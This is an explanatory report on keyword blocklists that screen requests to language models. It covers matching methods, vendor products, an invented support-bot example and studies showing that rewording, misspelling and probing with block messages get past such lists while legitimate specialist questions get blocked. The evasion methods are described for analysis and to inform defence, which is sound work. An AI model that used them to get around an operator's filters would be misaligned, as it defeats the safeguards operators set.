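# Keyword blocklists for language model requests: why rewording gets past them and why they block legitimate specialist questions

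## How a word list screens requests to a language model

A keyword blocklist, or blacklist, is a fixed list of words or phrases that a program compares with each request to a language model, which is software that generates text in response to text. If a listed word occurs in the request, the program blocks it before it reaches the model. The method is older than language models. The internet provider AOL was using it in 1996 to keep obscene words out of its registration forms. Companies that sell access to models, including Amazon and Microsoft, now offer it as one of their safety controls. A list takes minutes to set up, and anyone can read it to see what it covers. But because the program checks only whether listed words occur, it lets through users who reword a blocked request and blocks ordinary questions from people whose work involves those words.

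### The path of a request

A user's question passes through other software before it reaches the model. The application, such as the chat window on a company's website, usually adds standing instructions from the operator (the company or team that runs the service), the earlier messages of the conversation, and sometimes a file. A program called the *request filter* then checks the user's message, and if the message passes, it goes on to the model. A response filter may check the model's answer before the user sees it.

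The filter's position affects what the operator pays. *Denied words*, a help page for a commercial chatbot builder, describes both input and output filters. An input filter keeps a blocked message from reaching the model, while an output filter discards an answer that the model has already produced and the operator has normally already paid for. LiteLLM, a gateway program that can route a company's traffic to many different models, lets the operator run the same word rules before the call, after it, or during it, on each piece of the answer as it streams out.

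Operators install these filters for several reasons. One is to prevent misuse. LiteLLM ships with ready-made keyword categories for violence, self-harm, illegal weapons and prompt injection, which is text that tries to override the operator's instructions to the model. Another is to prevent leaks, since an employee may paste a customer's social security number, an access key or the codename of an unannounced project into a request that goes to an outside company. A third is to keep the assistant on topic. *Create your guardrail*, from Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), gives the example of a banking assistant that should avoid illegal investment advice, and AWS suggested adding competitors' names to the word list when it introduced the feature.

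A word list suits some of these better than others. An access key or a codename is a string of characters, and the operator wants to keep that exact string from leaking. Misuse depends on what somebody wants to do, and a topic depends on what a text is about, so neither has a fixed spelling. LiteLLM recommends its own keyword filter for cases where detecting sensitive information doesn't require a trained model. A codename fits that description much better than a would-be burglar's request does.

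### A support bot, and the words for its errors

The following example and its figures are invented, and the report reuses both later. A cybersecurity company that sells software to protect office computers runs a support bot built on a language model. Customers ask the bot how to install an update, why an alert went off, or what to do with a file that the software has locked away. The bot receives 10,000 requests a day, of which 9,980 are legitimate and 20 are misuse, such as requests to write a fraudulent e-mail or a program that spies on another person's computer.

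To stop the 20, the operator puts ten words on a blocklist:

- *exploit*, code that takes advantage of a security flaw
- *payload*, the part of an attack that does the damage
- *malware*, harmful software of any kind
- *ransomware*, which locks up files and demands money
- *phishing*, fraud by messages that imitate a trusted sender
- *backdoor*, a hidden way into a system
- *keylogger*, a program that records keystrokes
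- *shell*, a program in which one types commands to a computer
- *inject*, to slip commands into a place meant for data
- *password*

The filter blocks a request if any of the ten occurs in it as a whole word, in capitals or small letters.

A *hit* is a request in which the filter finds at least one listed word. The term covers only the finding. Whether the request deserved to be blocked is a separate question, and a person has to answer it. A *miss* is a request that the filter should have blocked and did not; statisticians call it a false negative. A *wrong block* is a legitimate request that the filter blocked, a false positive. Two ratios sum up a day's work:

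- recall = misuse requests blocked ÷ all misuse requests
- precision = misuse requests blocked ÷ all requests blocked

With 20 misuse requests a day, each one the bot misses lowers its recall by five percentage points. Neither recall nor precision is enough on its own to judge a filter. A filter that blocked all 10,000 requests would have 100% recall but 0.2% precision, while one that blocked only one request, correctly, would have 100% precision but 5% recall.

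The rarity of misuse also lowers precision, whatever words are on the list. Legitimate requests outnumber misuse by 499 to 1, so a filter that caught all 20 misuse requests and wrongly blocked only one legitimate request in 499 would still make 20 wrong blocks, for a precision of 50%. The ten-word list catches less of the misuse than this hypothetical filter and wrongly blocks a larger share of legitimate requests, because of how a security company's customers write.

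### Normalise, split, look up, act

A customer asks the bot, "Which PowerShell command resets the password for Shelley's account?" This is a routine support question about PowerShell, a Microsoft tool for typing commands to Windows.

The filter's first step is *normalisation*, which converts the text to one standard form so that differences in case, character variants and spacing do not prevent a match. Without this step, the entry "password" would not match "Password", because a computer treats "P" and "p" as different characters. In the product described in *Denied words*, the entry "crypto" matches both "CRYPTO" and "crypto!" because the filter ignores case and punctuation.

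Next the filter splits the text into words, here nine of them. Spaces make this fairly easy in English, though some programs keep "shelley's" as a single word and others split it into "shelley" and "s". Chinese and Japanese put no spaces between words, so splitting the text is a substantial task of its own.

The filter then compares each word with the list. The words "which" and "powershell" are not on it, but "password" is, so the request counts as a hit.

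Last, the filter acts on any match, usually by blocking the message. LiteLLM can instead mask the word, replacing it with a neutral tag and sending the rest of the message to the model. Several products can also record the match and let the message through (*detect-only mode*).

None of these steps depends on what the sentence means. The customer wants to help a colleague back into her account, but the look-up treats this request the same as a plan to steal the account because both contain the same eight-letter string. Under this method, called *exact match*, the rule fires whenever the listed string occurs in the text.

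The look-up can, however, follow different rules about what counts as an occurrence. The table applies four of them to the customer's sentence.

| Rule | Fires when | Entries tried | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substring | the letters occur anywhere, even inside a longer word | shell, password | three matches: Power**shell**, **Shell**ey's, **password** |
| Whole word | a complete word equals the entry | shell, password | one match: **password** |
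| Phrase | the listed words stand side by side in that order | steal password | no match |
| Regular expression | the text fits a pattern | `\bpasswords?\b` | one match: **password** |

A regular expression, or regex, is a pattern that matches a set of strings. In the table, `\b` marks the edge of a word and `s?` an optional s, so one pattern covers both "password" and "passwords". Regular expressions work best on text with a fixed format. LiteLLM's documentation includes one for AWS access keys, which matches the letters AKIA followed by exactly sixteen capital letters or digits. Hardly any legitimate sentence contains such a string, and a key can't be reworded and still work.

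Products mix these rules, sometimes in ways an operator would not guess. LiteLLM matches the single words in its categories as whole words, but it matches phrases of several words as substrings. An operator who finds the entry "shell" too broad might replace it with "shell command". The new entry would match the customer's question because "PowerShell command" contains "shell command", although the old entry would not have matched "PowerShell".

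### The Scunthorpe problem

Substring matching can block harmless words that happen to contain a banned string, a failure known as the Scunthorpe problem after a town in England. RISKS Digest (1996), an internet forum on the hazards of computer systems, reported that Doug Blackie tried to register with AOL, but the program rejected his registration when he entered his surname and his home town, Scunthorpe. The second to fifth letters of the town's name spell an obscenity, and the program searched for that string without regard to the letters on either side. After talking to AOL's staff in Dublin, Blackie found that he could register if he gave his town as "Sconthorpe".

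AOL then officially adopted the misspelling. According to Tedium (2016), customer support told a puzzled user that the town now had a different name for signing in to AOL, and a spokeswoman told the local newspaper that the company had renamed the town while it worked on a fix. Rob Kling, a computer scientist, commented in RISKS Digest that cutting out people's identities in the name of decency itself raised a question of decency.

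People usually cite the incident as an example of a wrong block, but it also shows the opposite error. Blackie changed the u in the town's name to an o, and the filter let him through, although any human reader would have recognised the town, and would have recognised the obscenity just as easily in a similar disguise. Both errors happened because the program compared letters, so it stopped an innocent name that contained the blocked letters and passed a near-copy that did not.

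The moderator of RISKS Digest added that earlier issues had reported side effects from other filters, on "couples" and "xxx". *Taboo toponymy*, a post on the linguists' blog Language Log, calls the substring method much more dangerous than searching for whole words. For example, "specialist" contains "Cialis", the name of a drug often advertised in spam e-mail. The support bot's list includes "shell", which appears in "PowerShell", and "inject", which appears in "injection", a type of attack that the company's own product is meant to prevent.

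Whole-word matching would have been enough in the Scunthorpe case, and it was already two decades old when Blackie tried to register. *Efficient String Matching* (Aho and Corasick, 1975) describes a program that the technical libraries of Bell Laboratories used in the early 1970s to search article titles. A librarian searching for "ion" usually wanted titles with "ions" but not every title with "motion", so the program let librarians specify whether each keyword could have extra letters on the right, the left, both sides or neither. Allowing neither, the strictest setting, is whole-word matching. It would not help the customer who used "password" as a separate word and meant no harm.

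### Thousands of words in one pass

The simplest way to check a message against a list is to look for each entry in turn at every position in the text. The time this takes grows with the number of entries multiplied by the length of the text, so a list of 10,000 entries takes about a thousand times as long as a list of ten. Aho and Corasick found a method whose scanning time does not depend on the number of entries.

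Their program first turns the list into a single machine with numbered states, each representing the beginning of some listed word. For their sample list of "he", "she", "his" and "hers", the machine has ten states, including one for nothing yet, one for "h", one for "he" and one for "s". Words with the same beginning share states, so "he", "his" and "hers" share the state for "h". The machine then reads the text once, updating its state with each character. If the next character does not continue any listed word from the current state, the machine switches to the state for the longest ending of what it has just read that could still be the start of a listed word, without going back in the text.

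Aho and Corasick run the machine on the word "ushers". No listed word begins with u, so the machine stays at the start. The letters s, h and e then take it to the state for "she", where it reports both "she" and the "he" inside it. The next letter is r, and no listed word begins with "sher", so the machine falls back to the state for "he". The r takes it from there to "her", and the last s completes "hers". The machine finds these three overlapping words while reading each letter only once.

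They proved that the machine makes fewer than two moves per character of text, however long the list. A message of 2,000 characters therefore takes fewer than 4,000 moves, with ten entries or with ten thousand. The program builds the machine once, before the first message arrives, in a time that grows in proportion to the total length of the entries. The library's search program gave them a practical test, with a file of about 150,000 citations and ten million characters:

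| Keywords | Old program | New program |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.79 hours | 0.18 hours |
| 24 | 1.27 hours | 0.21 hours |

Going from 15 keywords to 24, an increase of 60%, made the old program 61% slower and the new one 17% slower. The running times come from a 1970s Honeywell computer and are out of date, but the pattern still applies to a blocklist, where a longer list adds little to the time a user waits. For whole-word matching, a hash table gives the same benefit more simply, because the time it takes to find an entry hardly depends on how many entries there are.

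Word lists also take little compute because they need no second model. LiteLLM's filter runs on the operator's own machine and makes no outside calls. Microsoft says its guardrails add roughly 50 to 100 milliseconds at each point where they check a conversation. That figure covers its safety checks in general, including trained models that score text for violence or hate, so it doesn't measure the delay from a word look-up alone.

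Lists are also predictable. The same text checked against the same list always gives the same result, and when a customer complains, the operator can point to the entry that matched. However, AWS continually updates its ready-made profanity list, so a message that passed last month may not pass today even though the operator has changed nothing. Microsoft warns that a new term can take about five minutes to take effect, and a test before then will wrongly suggest that the filter misses it. LiteLLM describes a worse problem. If the program rejects a category file because its path is wrong, the category keeps running with no rules. The start-up log records this, but users will not report it because they see only that their messages go through.

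### What current products offer

Amazon Bedrock is an AWS service that rents out language models from several developers. AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations* describes its word filter, which works by exact match. The operator can list up to 10,000 items of at most three words each, so "steal a password" is allowed but "how to steal a password" is too long. For each item, the operator chooses one action for prompts and one for responses. BLOCK replaces the text with a prepared message, while NONE takes no action but reports that the item was detected.

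The limits of 10,000 phrases and three words per phrase have not changed since AWS introduced the feature. The choice of action is newer. In October 2024, AWS's *GuardrailCustomWord*, the technical reference for the filter's output, listed only BLOCKED as a possible value. The current version lists BLOCKED and NONE, and also has a field for whether the filter detected the word. Older Bedrock guides that describe only blocking are out of date on this point.

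"Exact match" leaves open whether the entry "competitor" blocks a message about "competitors". According to Barking Iguana, a personal blog with study notes for an AWS examination, it does not, because Bedrock matches whole words and ignores case. This is second-hand evidence, but an operator can check it in a minute with two test messages. Under this rule, the support bot's list would let "passwords", "exploits" and "backdoors" through.

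On Microsoft Azure, the operator can choose exact match or a regular expression for each entry. A list can hold up to 10,000 terms, with up to 1,000 characters per entry, and the operator applies it to either prompts or completions (the model's responses). Regular expressions make this filter much more flexible than Bedrock's three-word phrases, but they can be hard for other people on the team to read, which makes the list less transparent than a plain one.

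Microsoft now presents blocklists in its guides under the name Microsoft Foundry, its platform for building AI applications. In its guide to the Foundry portal, Microsoft labels blocklists a preview and restricts them to Azure OpenAI models, so an operator who runs another developer's model on the platform cannot count on having them. Preview versions may also change in ways that break existing programs. Operators can use a ready-made list of English profanities there alongside their own lists. Microsoft begins its blocklist guides by saying that its configurable content filters are sufficient for most moderation, and it reserves blocklists for terms specific to a customer's case. Microsoft sells both, so it has no obvious reason to understate the usefulness of blocklists.

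The smaller products differ in how they match and block words. *Denied words* gives the same limit of 10,000 entries, with up to 100 characters in each, and rules out partial matches, so "crypto" does not match "cryptography". LiteLLM assigns a severity to each keyword in its categories, and the operator sets the level at which the filter starts blocking, which is medium by default. Because the severity is assigned to the word, a high-severity word keeps its rating even in a harmless sentence.

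### Which text the filter checks, and what the user learns

A word list can only screen text that the filter receives, and products also differ in which text that is. In a chat, the application normally sends the earlier messages along with each new one so that the model can follow the conversation. According to Microsoft's newer guide to guardrails, the checks for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm apply to the latest user message. That passage doesn't mention blocklists, so the operator of a list on Azure would need to test whether it also screens earlier messages.

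If the support bot's filter checked the whole conversation, a customer who mentioned a password in the first message would have the second, third and fourth blocked too, even if those only said thank you, because the application resends the first message each time. A filter that checks only the latest message avoids this, but it ignores earlier messages that the model still receives.

Pasted files are more likely to trigger the filter because a long text has more words that might be on the list. A customer of the security company who has a problem with an alert will often paste in the log. The log is several hundred lines written by the software, and one "payload" anywhere in it is enough for a match. Microsoft lets the application mark a passage as a document, which makes two more checks available. One looks for instructions hidden in the document to mislead the model, and the other tests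 whether the answer keeps to what the document contains. Both judge content rather than match words against a list. For images, LiteLLM has a vision model write a description and applies the word rules to that. The result then depends on which words the model uses, and the user waits longer.

Word lists are harder to apply to responses that stream to the user piece by piece. LiteLLM checks each piece as it arrives, so an obvious case to test is whether it catches a listed word split across two pieces. Azure cuts the response off when a listed word appears, so the user gets only part of the answer.

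On AWS, the operator writes the message that users see when a prompt is blocked, and can write a different one for blocked responses. *Denied words* describes a product in which the operator can send the user to a prepared passage of the conversation. Azure returns an error to the application, with a text that attributes the block to a content management policy and adds, "Please modify your prompt and retry." The error details show that a custom blocklist was responsible, which the application can pass on to the user or withhold. LiteLLM's errors are more specific. They include the name of the pattern that matched and, in one documented example, the keyword itself, "weapon".

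The support bot's operator has to choose between these styles, which is awkward because everyone who is blocked sees the same message. If the message names the word "password", a customer with a locked account can see what happened and write "login" instead, but so can someone trying to break into an account. If the message doesn't name the word, the customer may try a few more phrasings and then telephone, while someone intent on misuse has more patience and can try many more.

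## Why reworded requests get past the list

A customer who writes "login" instead of "password" to the support bot is making the same request. The list has no entry for "login", so the filter lets the message through, and the model answers it as it would have answered the original.

The operator listed "password" to keep people from breaking into other people's accounts. But people can word a request for help with this in many ways, and the list blocks only the wordings that contain a listed term.

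In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) distinguish two kinds of rule an operator might want to enforce. A syntactic rule restricts the text itself, such as a ban on a given set of slurs. A semantic rule restricts what the text means, such as a ban on explaining how to do something illegal. A program can always check a syntactic rule by looking for a pattern, but a text can pass every pattern check and still carry the forbidden meaning. For an access key, the two kinds of rule block the same texts, but for misuse they do not, and a word list enforces only the syntactic kind.

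### How much of an idea a list can cover

Many people get past a list by accident. If the list blocks "password", a customer may write "passcode", mistype it as "pasword", or ask in German about her "Passwort". Other people know or suspect that there is a list and look for wording it doesn't cover. A list that stops most people who aren't trying to avoid it can still fail to stop anyone who is.

Suppose that an idea has 50 possible wordings and that people use some far more often than others. The second most common wording turns up half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on down to the fiftieth. If the operator lists the *k* most common wordings, then

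share of casual uses caught = (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*k*) ÷ (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/50)

The bottom sum is about 4.50. The top sum for the ten most common wordings is about 2.93, so a blocklist of those ten wordings catches 65% of casual uses.

| Wordings listed | Casual uses caught | Average tries for someone who searches |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 1.2 |
| 20 | 80% | 1.6 |
| 40 | 95% | 4.6 |
| 49 | 99.6% | 25.5 |
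| 50 | 100% | no wording left |

The last column assumes that the person picks wordings at random and never repeats one. The average number of tries is then 51 divided by one more than the number of unlisted wordings.

The first ten entries catch 65% of requests from casual users, while entries 31 to 40 add about six percentage points. An operator could reasonably stop at 40 entries and accept missing the remaining 5%. Someone who keeps trying needs three or four extra messages to get past those 40 entries. As long as one wording remains unlisted, everyone who persists eventually gets through, so the list's recall among these users, counted by person, is zero.

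Measuring recall per request can hide this. If a user's first four wordings are on the list and the fifth is not, the operator records four blocks out of five misuse requests, a recall of 80%, even though the user now has the answer. More blocked attempts before the user succeeds would raise the measured recall further.

The coverage figures also depend on there being only 50 wordings. If there were 500, with frequencies falling in the same way, a list of the 40 most common would catch 63% of casual uses instead of 95%. An operator seldom knows whether the true number is closer to 50 or 500, because wordings that nobody has thought of don't appear in any count.

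The number of possible phrasings grows quickly with the number of words in a request. Each word in "reset colleague's password" has many substitutes, such as "recover" for "reset" or "teammate's" for "colleague's". If each word has eight options, including the original, there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 phrasings, not counting changes in word order. Five words with eight options each would give 32,768 phrasings, more than three times the number of entries an Azure blocklist can hold.

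An operator can cover all 512 phrasings with a single regular expression instead of listing each one, but somebody still has to think of the 24 words in it. Listing only the eight alternatives for "password" would also catch all 512, but it would block every other message that contains any of those words. Adding synonyms therefore catches more prohibited requests from casual users, but it usually blocks more legitimate ones too.

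### Why a missed request still works

People reworded messages to get past filters long before language models existed. Someone who disguises a word on social media still needs other people to recognise it, and the heavier the disguise, the fewer people do. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026), a study of the coded wording that social media users adopt, includes a measure of the point at which readers stop understanding it.

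Rewording a request is much less likely to cause misunderstanding with a language model, because developers train these models on enormous amounts of text in many languages, including slang and spelling mistakes. A model will usually answer a question about a "pasword" or a "Passwort" as readily as one about a password. If it does misunderstand, the user can see this at once and rephrase the question.

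The filter in front of the model recognises only the ten words on the support bot's list, perhaps with a few variants, while the model can interpret nearly anything a customer might write. Any wording that the model can interpret and the filter does not list will get through and still work as a request. If the bot were an old-fashioned menu that accepted only fixed commands, a reworded command would also get past the filter, but it would then do nothing.

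Better models may widen this gap. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, tested eight openly available image generators on 6,432 prompts for risky pictures and measured how often they produced what was requested. The oldest model, Stable Diffusion 1.4, produced a risky image for 79% of the prompts on average, and HiDream, one of the strongest, did so for 90%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that stronger models follow instructions better, including harmful ones. Stable Diffusion 3, another strong model, scored 92%, but the researchers had used it to decide which prompts to keep, so its score is probably too high.

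The comparison did not vary the wording of the prompts, so it is only indirect evidence about blocklists. A blocklist does not change when the operator replaces the model behind it with a better one. If the new model can follow vaguer or more roundabout requests, more of the requests that the list misses will get the answer the user wanted.

### What a block message gives away

If the error message includes the blocked keyword, as LiteLLM's can, a user looking for an unlisted wording has to replace only that word. If the message contains a second listed word, the next error includes that one.

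The customer's nine-word question about Shelley's account contains only one listed word, "password". If the error message names that word, she needs one new attempt. If it doesn't, and she changes one word at a time in no particular order, she needs five attempts on average and nine at most. Withholding the word slows her and an attacker equally but stops neither.

Exact matching is so predictable that even a refusal with no explanation helps anyone trying to work out what the list contains. If a message is blocked, they know it contains a listed term, and if it passes, they know it contains none.

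A customer who happens to use a listed word may be blocked once or twice, while someone who tries a dozen phrasings of the same request is blocked a dozen times in a row. An operator who reviews the sequence of messages can notice the person who persists, even though the list will let the last message through. Glukhov and colleagues argue that operators should treat filtering as a computer security problem and use the usual methods of that field, such as monitoring users and controlling who has access.

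### Synonyms in image prompts

In *Latent Guard*, Liu, Khakzar and colleagues (2024) measured how synonyms affect an ordinary blocklist, which they were comparing with a filter of their own. They studied image generation and their figures are now two years old, but the design isolates the effect well.

Liu and colleagues started from lists of harmful concepts and had a language model write short captions, each containing the exact word for one concept. The model then wrote a safe version of each caption. For the synonym test, they replaced only the concept word in each harmful caption. The blocklist searched for the original concept words as substrings. Accuracy is the share of all captions, harmful and safe, that the blocklist classified correctly.

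| Blocklist | Accuracy with the listed word | Accuracy with a synonym |
|---|---|---|
| 578 concepts | 80.5% | 54.9% |
| 145 concepts | 89.5% | 48.2% |

The test sets contained as many safe captions as harmful ones, so a filter that blocked nothing would have scored 50%. Both lists scored close to that when tested with synonyms.

Recall fell by twice as many percentage points as accuracy, because the safe captions were the same in both tests and all of the lost accuracy came from the harmful half. The drop in recall was about 51 points for the longer list and 83 for the shorter one. Since recall can't have been above 100% to begin with, the longer list caught at most 49% of the reworded captions and the shorter one at most 17%.

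The longer list did better partly by luck. Liu and colleagues point out that the language model sometimes chose synonyms that were themselves on the list, which happens more often the longer a list is. But the longer list also seems to have blocked more safe captions. If both lists caught every harmful caption that contained a listed word, as they should have, their accuracy in the first column implies that the longer list blocked 39% of the safe captions and the shorter one 21%.

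Replacing a word with a synonym removed most of the list's effect, and Liu and colleagues also checked whether the reworded captions still produced harmful images. They generated images from all the captions with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and ran two automatic detectors, which flagged 23.2% of the images from captions with the original word and 22.3% of those from captions with a synonym. The detectors make mistakes on generated images, so the absolute figures are uncertain. But the two rates are nearly equal, so rewording hardly reduced the harm.

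In this experiment, a model supplied one synonym for each concept, as a casual user might, without trying to beat the list. Liu and colleagues also tried the 578-concept list on Unsafe Diffusion, an existing collection that includes prompts written by real users of image generators. Without any filter, the detectors classified 47.1% of the resulting images as inappropriate. With the list, 31.5% were, so it prevented about a third of the inappropriate images. This is a real benefit, measured on prompts from people who did not know what the list contained. It is well short of the 95% in the invented example, probably because the prompts expressed their ideas in many more ways than the list's creators had foreseen.

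Recent work on chat models mostly assumes this weakness without testing it. *Sentra-Guard* (2025) and Rzepka, Muraji and Obayashi (2026), in *Evaluating Lightweight Embedding Guardrails for Cost-Effective Misalignment Mitigation*, both describe keyword filters as fast and easy to get past by rewording. Rzepka and colleagues, who built filters for a chatbot on Japanese export controls, tested two methods based on meaning but no keyword filter, so their remark is expert opinion, not a finding. Maiorano (2026), in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, tested a small set of regular expressions and found that they blocked fewer attacks after a language model had paraphrased the attacks.

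### Banned tags on Instagram

The hypothetical searcher in the arithmetic works alone and starts with no prior knowledge, but in practice people can share what they find. In 2012 Instagram stopped showing search results for some of the most common topic tags used by groups that present eating disorders as a reasonable way of life. *Thyghgapp* (2016), a study led by Stevie Chancellor, then a doctoral student at Georgia Tech, used 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 to examine what happened next.

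Use of the tags that Instagram banned fell sharply, but according to Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016), users replaced them with near-copies that differed by a letter or two. The researchers followed 17 moderated terms and found an average of about 40 variants of each, and 107 of one. A modern blocklist could easily hold all of the roughly 680 variants, but Instagram could list a variant only after people had begun to use it.

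Posts with the new tags drew 15 to 30% more likes and comments than posts with the originals. Munmun De Choudhury, one of the researchers, attributed this to the search function, which now returned dozens of similar tags instead of one. Another explanation is that the most committed members were the most likely to adopt the new spellings. The study followed one platform with no comparison group, so it can't distinguish between these explanations or show how active the groups would have been without the ban.

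Unusual spellings can also arise without a ban. Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017), in *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia*, examined more than two million Instagram posts from the same community and found that unusual spellings became more frequent over time. They note that online groups also use their own spellings to build solidarity and set themselves apart from outsiders. A group may start using a spelling to avoid a filter and keep it as part of the group's identity.

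A newer study of TikTok, *From #Dr00gtiktok to #harmreduction* (Bouzoubaa, Guo and colleagues, 2025), points further in that direction. The researchers analysed 2,333 hashtags about drugs and other substances and found that most of this material concerned recovery, support and coping. They attribute the choice of tags more to communities forming around shared interests than to widespread attempts to avoid moderation. However, they looked only at public posts that TikTok's system had surfaced, and successful moderation would have removed some evasive posts from that sample.

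An operator who finds an unlisted wording in the logs should not assume that the user was hiding something. People on Instagram changed their spelling because of the filter, but many TikTok users seem to have chosen their words with other users in mind. The wording alone doesn't show which happened, and a filter that treats every unusual spelling as evasion will be wrong about many people.

These studies cover social networks, where a variant isn't much use until it has caught on among thousands of readers. A person writing to a language model needs only the model to understand, so a new variant is useful the first time someone tries it. The Instagram figures may therefore understate how quickly variants can appear in requests to a chatbot.

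### What the theoretical limits prove

Two groups of researchers have asked whether any filter, however sophisticated, could catch every reworded request. Both concluded that none could, but each conclusion depends on particular assumptions.

Glukhov and colleagues begin with Rice's theorem, which states that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Users often send code to language models or ask for it, so no filter can judge every such request correctly by what the code would do. The theorem assumes an idealised computer with unlimited memory, and they concede that it does not strictly apply to real machines. They point to virus detection, where defenders have struggled with the same question for decades, as a sign that the difficulty is also practical.

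They then prove their own result about the model's answers, for texts of limited length. It assumes that the model can follow a user's instruction to recode its answer by any reversible rule. It also assumes that a forbidden text remains forbidden after recoding if the reader can reverse the rule, much as a translation of a secret still reveals it to anyone who reads both languages.

Suppose a filter permits some texts and forbids others. For any permitted text, some reversible rule turns a forbidden text into it. The filter cannot detect whether the user has that rule, so by the second premise it should forbid the permitted text too, which is a contradiction. A filter avoids this contradiction only if it permits everything or permits nothing.

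The proof is sound, but it describes a worst case. Real models make errors when they follow complicated rules, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge, although access to other software can make them more reliable. Hardly any customers of the support bot want a coded answer, so a filter that judged texts at face value would still be right about nearly all of the traffic. The theorem also doesn't cover requests, and Glukhov and colleagues say they have no equivalent proof for them. They mention one strict solution, which is to accept only inputs or outputs approved in advance. A fixed menu of questions would prevent rewording, but the support bot would then lose most of its usefulness as a chatbot.

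*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) shows that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there can be a language model and a source of harmful prompts it responds to, such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the two sources apart. The proof assumes that cryptographers can make time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve. A model with enough computing time can solve such a puzzle and find what it hides, but a faster filter has to judge the prompt before it could solve the puzzle.

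The assumption about speed is reasonable. Operators use filters because they need less computation than the model. If a filter were as powerful as the model, the operator could use it to answer the questions, but it would then need a check of its own. The argument is weaker on the model. The theorem proves that a model of this kind exists, and Ball and colleagues admit that the one they construct behaves in a contrived way. They reply that contrived flaws have become real before, citing the 2016 theft of more than 60 million dollars from a program on the cryptocurrency network Ethereum through a weakness that experts had considered a curiosity. The example is a good reason not to dismiss the theorem, but it doesn't show how often a model in actual use would behave this way.

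Neither theorem gives a failure rate for the support bot, and users can get past its keyword list without cryptography by writing "login". The theorems matter more for any filter the operator might buy to replace the list. A filter that judges meaning could recognise "login", "passcode" and "Passwort" as the same request and so stop many more casual users. But Ball and colleagues' result means that its seller could not guarantee, for every possible model, that it would stop someone determined to get past it.

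## Why the list blocks legitimate specialist questions

A customer of a security company asked its support bot a question containing the word "password" and was blocked. She got her answer when she tried again with "login". Most of the people the bot blocks aren't trying to evade anything. They used an ordinary security term, and many of them can't tell what they did wrong.

When a specialist's harmless question contains a listed term as a complete word, the filter blocks it, as the operator configured it to. This differs from the Scunthorpe problem, in which a program finds a banned string inside an innocent word.

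### Words with several senses

Technicians "kill" a process when they end a program that has stopped responding, so a list meant to catch threats of violence would block a question about how to do it. The support bot's list has several entries like this. Programmers call the data in a message between two programs its "payload", and they "inject" a component when one part of a program passes it to another that needs it. Linux administrators routinely open a shell on their own machines, though the word also appears in requests about breaking into someone else's.

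People use the surrounding words to tell which meaning of a word is intended, usually without noticing that there was a choice, but a blocklist of single words matches the word regardless of context.

Ambiguity explains only some of the wrong blocks, though. "Ransomware", "phishing" and "keylogger" each have one meaning, and "password" essentially does too. Legitimate customers use these words in the same sense the operator had in mind.

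### Naming a fraud without committing it

Some customers name a harmful thing because they want to be rid of it. A victim might ask, "Someone in accounts opened a phishing e-mail. What should we do first?" Someone trying not to become a victim might ask, "How do I stop malware from spreading?" The words that show their purpose ("what should we do", "stop") are not on the list.

Security staff, journalists and victims need a word for a fraud in order to discuss it, while somebody who intends harm can often just describe what he wants. "Write an e-mail from a bank asking the customer to confirm her card number" is a request for a phishing e-mail, but it contains none of the ten listed words. A husband can also request a keylogger without using any of them, by asking for a program that sends him everything his wife types.

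An operator usually builds a blocklist from the vocabulary of a worrying subject. Specialists in that subject use those words most, so the list is likely to block their legitimate questions.

Early in 2023, Midjourney, a service that makes pictures from written descriptions, banned words for the reproductive system to stop users from making pornography. PetaPixel's *Midjourney Bans Words About the Reproductive System to Fight AI Porn* (2023) lists "placenta", "fallopian tubes", "sperm" and "cervix" among the banned words, and reports that Midjourney sometimes temporarily locked out users who tried one. "Liver" and "kidney" were allowed, so a kidney specialist could illustrate a lecture with Midjourney, but a gynaecologist would have had great difficulty. The Intercept's *AI Art Sites Censor Prompts About Abortion* (2023) reports that Midjourney also blocked "speculum", the basic tool of a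 gynaecological examination, but accepted "stethoscope" and produced pictures of an antique one.

One of the people it blocked was Julia Rockwell, a clinical data analyst in North Carolina. She wanted a fun picture of a placenta to give a friend, a cell biologist who studies the organ. Rockwell then tried "gynecological exam", which failed, and the British spelling, "gynaecological", which worked. The pictures showed nudity and injuries unrelated to any medical treatment. When a reporter for The Intercept typed the same phrase, one result showed a naked woman with a slash across her throat.

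The list blocked a prompt for a biologist's present but let through the gore it was supposed to prevent. Midjourney did have a reason to distrust Rockwell's innocent phrase, because the model turned it into something ugly. Bill Howe, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, traced the problem to the pictures companies use to train such models, and argued that they should fix it there. In his view, they restrict prompts because that is cheapest and quickest, and the result is "tons of false positives and tons of false negatives".

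Midjourney's owner, David Holz, told The Intercept that he was testing a replacement that would be "much smarter" and would not rely on banned words. The old system lasted until May 2023.

### Which questions a customer can reword

A customer who works out which word caused the block can sometimes ask the question without it. The support bot's list blocks all six questions below. The company, the feature and the alert are fictitious.

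| Legitimate question | Listed word | Can the customer reword it? |
|---|---|---|
| I forgot my password. How do I get back in? | password | Yes: "I'm locked out of my account." |
| Is this e-mail from my bank phishing? | phishing | Yes: "Is this e-mail from my bank genuine?" |
| Which shell do I need for the Linux installer? | shell | Yes, less exactly: "Where do I type the installer's commands?" |
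| How do I switch on Ransomware Guard? | ransomware | No, that is the feature's name |
| What does "Exploit attempt stopped in browser" mean? | exploit | No, the answer depends on the exact alert |
| Why does the scan stop here? (with a log of 300 lines) | payload | Only by editing the log |

The first three customers lose a minute or two, provided they guess correctly which word triggered the block. The fourth is stuck because the company's own marketing uses the blocked word. A firm that sells protection against ransomware will probably put "ransomware" in its product names, menus and manual, and its customers will then repeat it to the bot.

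If the fifth customer writes "a warning about my browser" instead of quoting the alert, his description could fit a dozen alerts, and the bot may explain the wrong one. That explanation might even falsely reassure him, which is worse than no answer.

The sixth customer didn't write the listed word herself and may not have seen it. To get the log past the blocklist, she would have to search 300 lines for a word that the error message may not include, then delete or change a line that may explain the fault.

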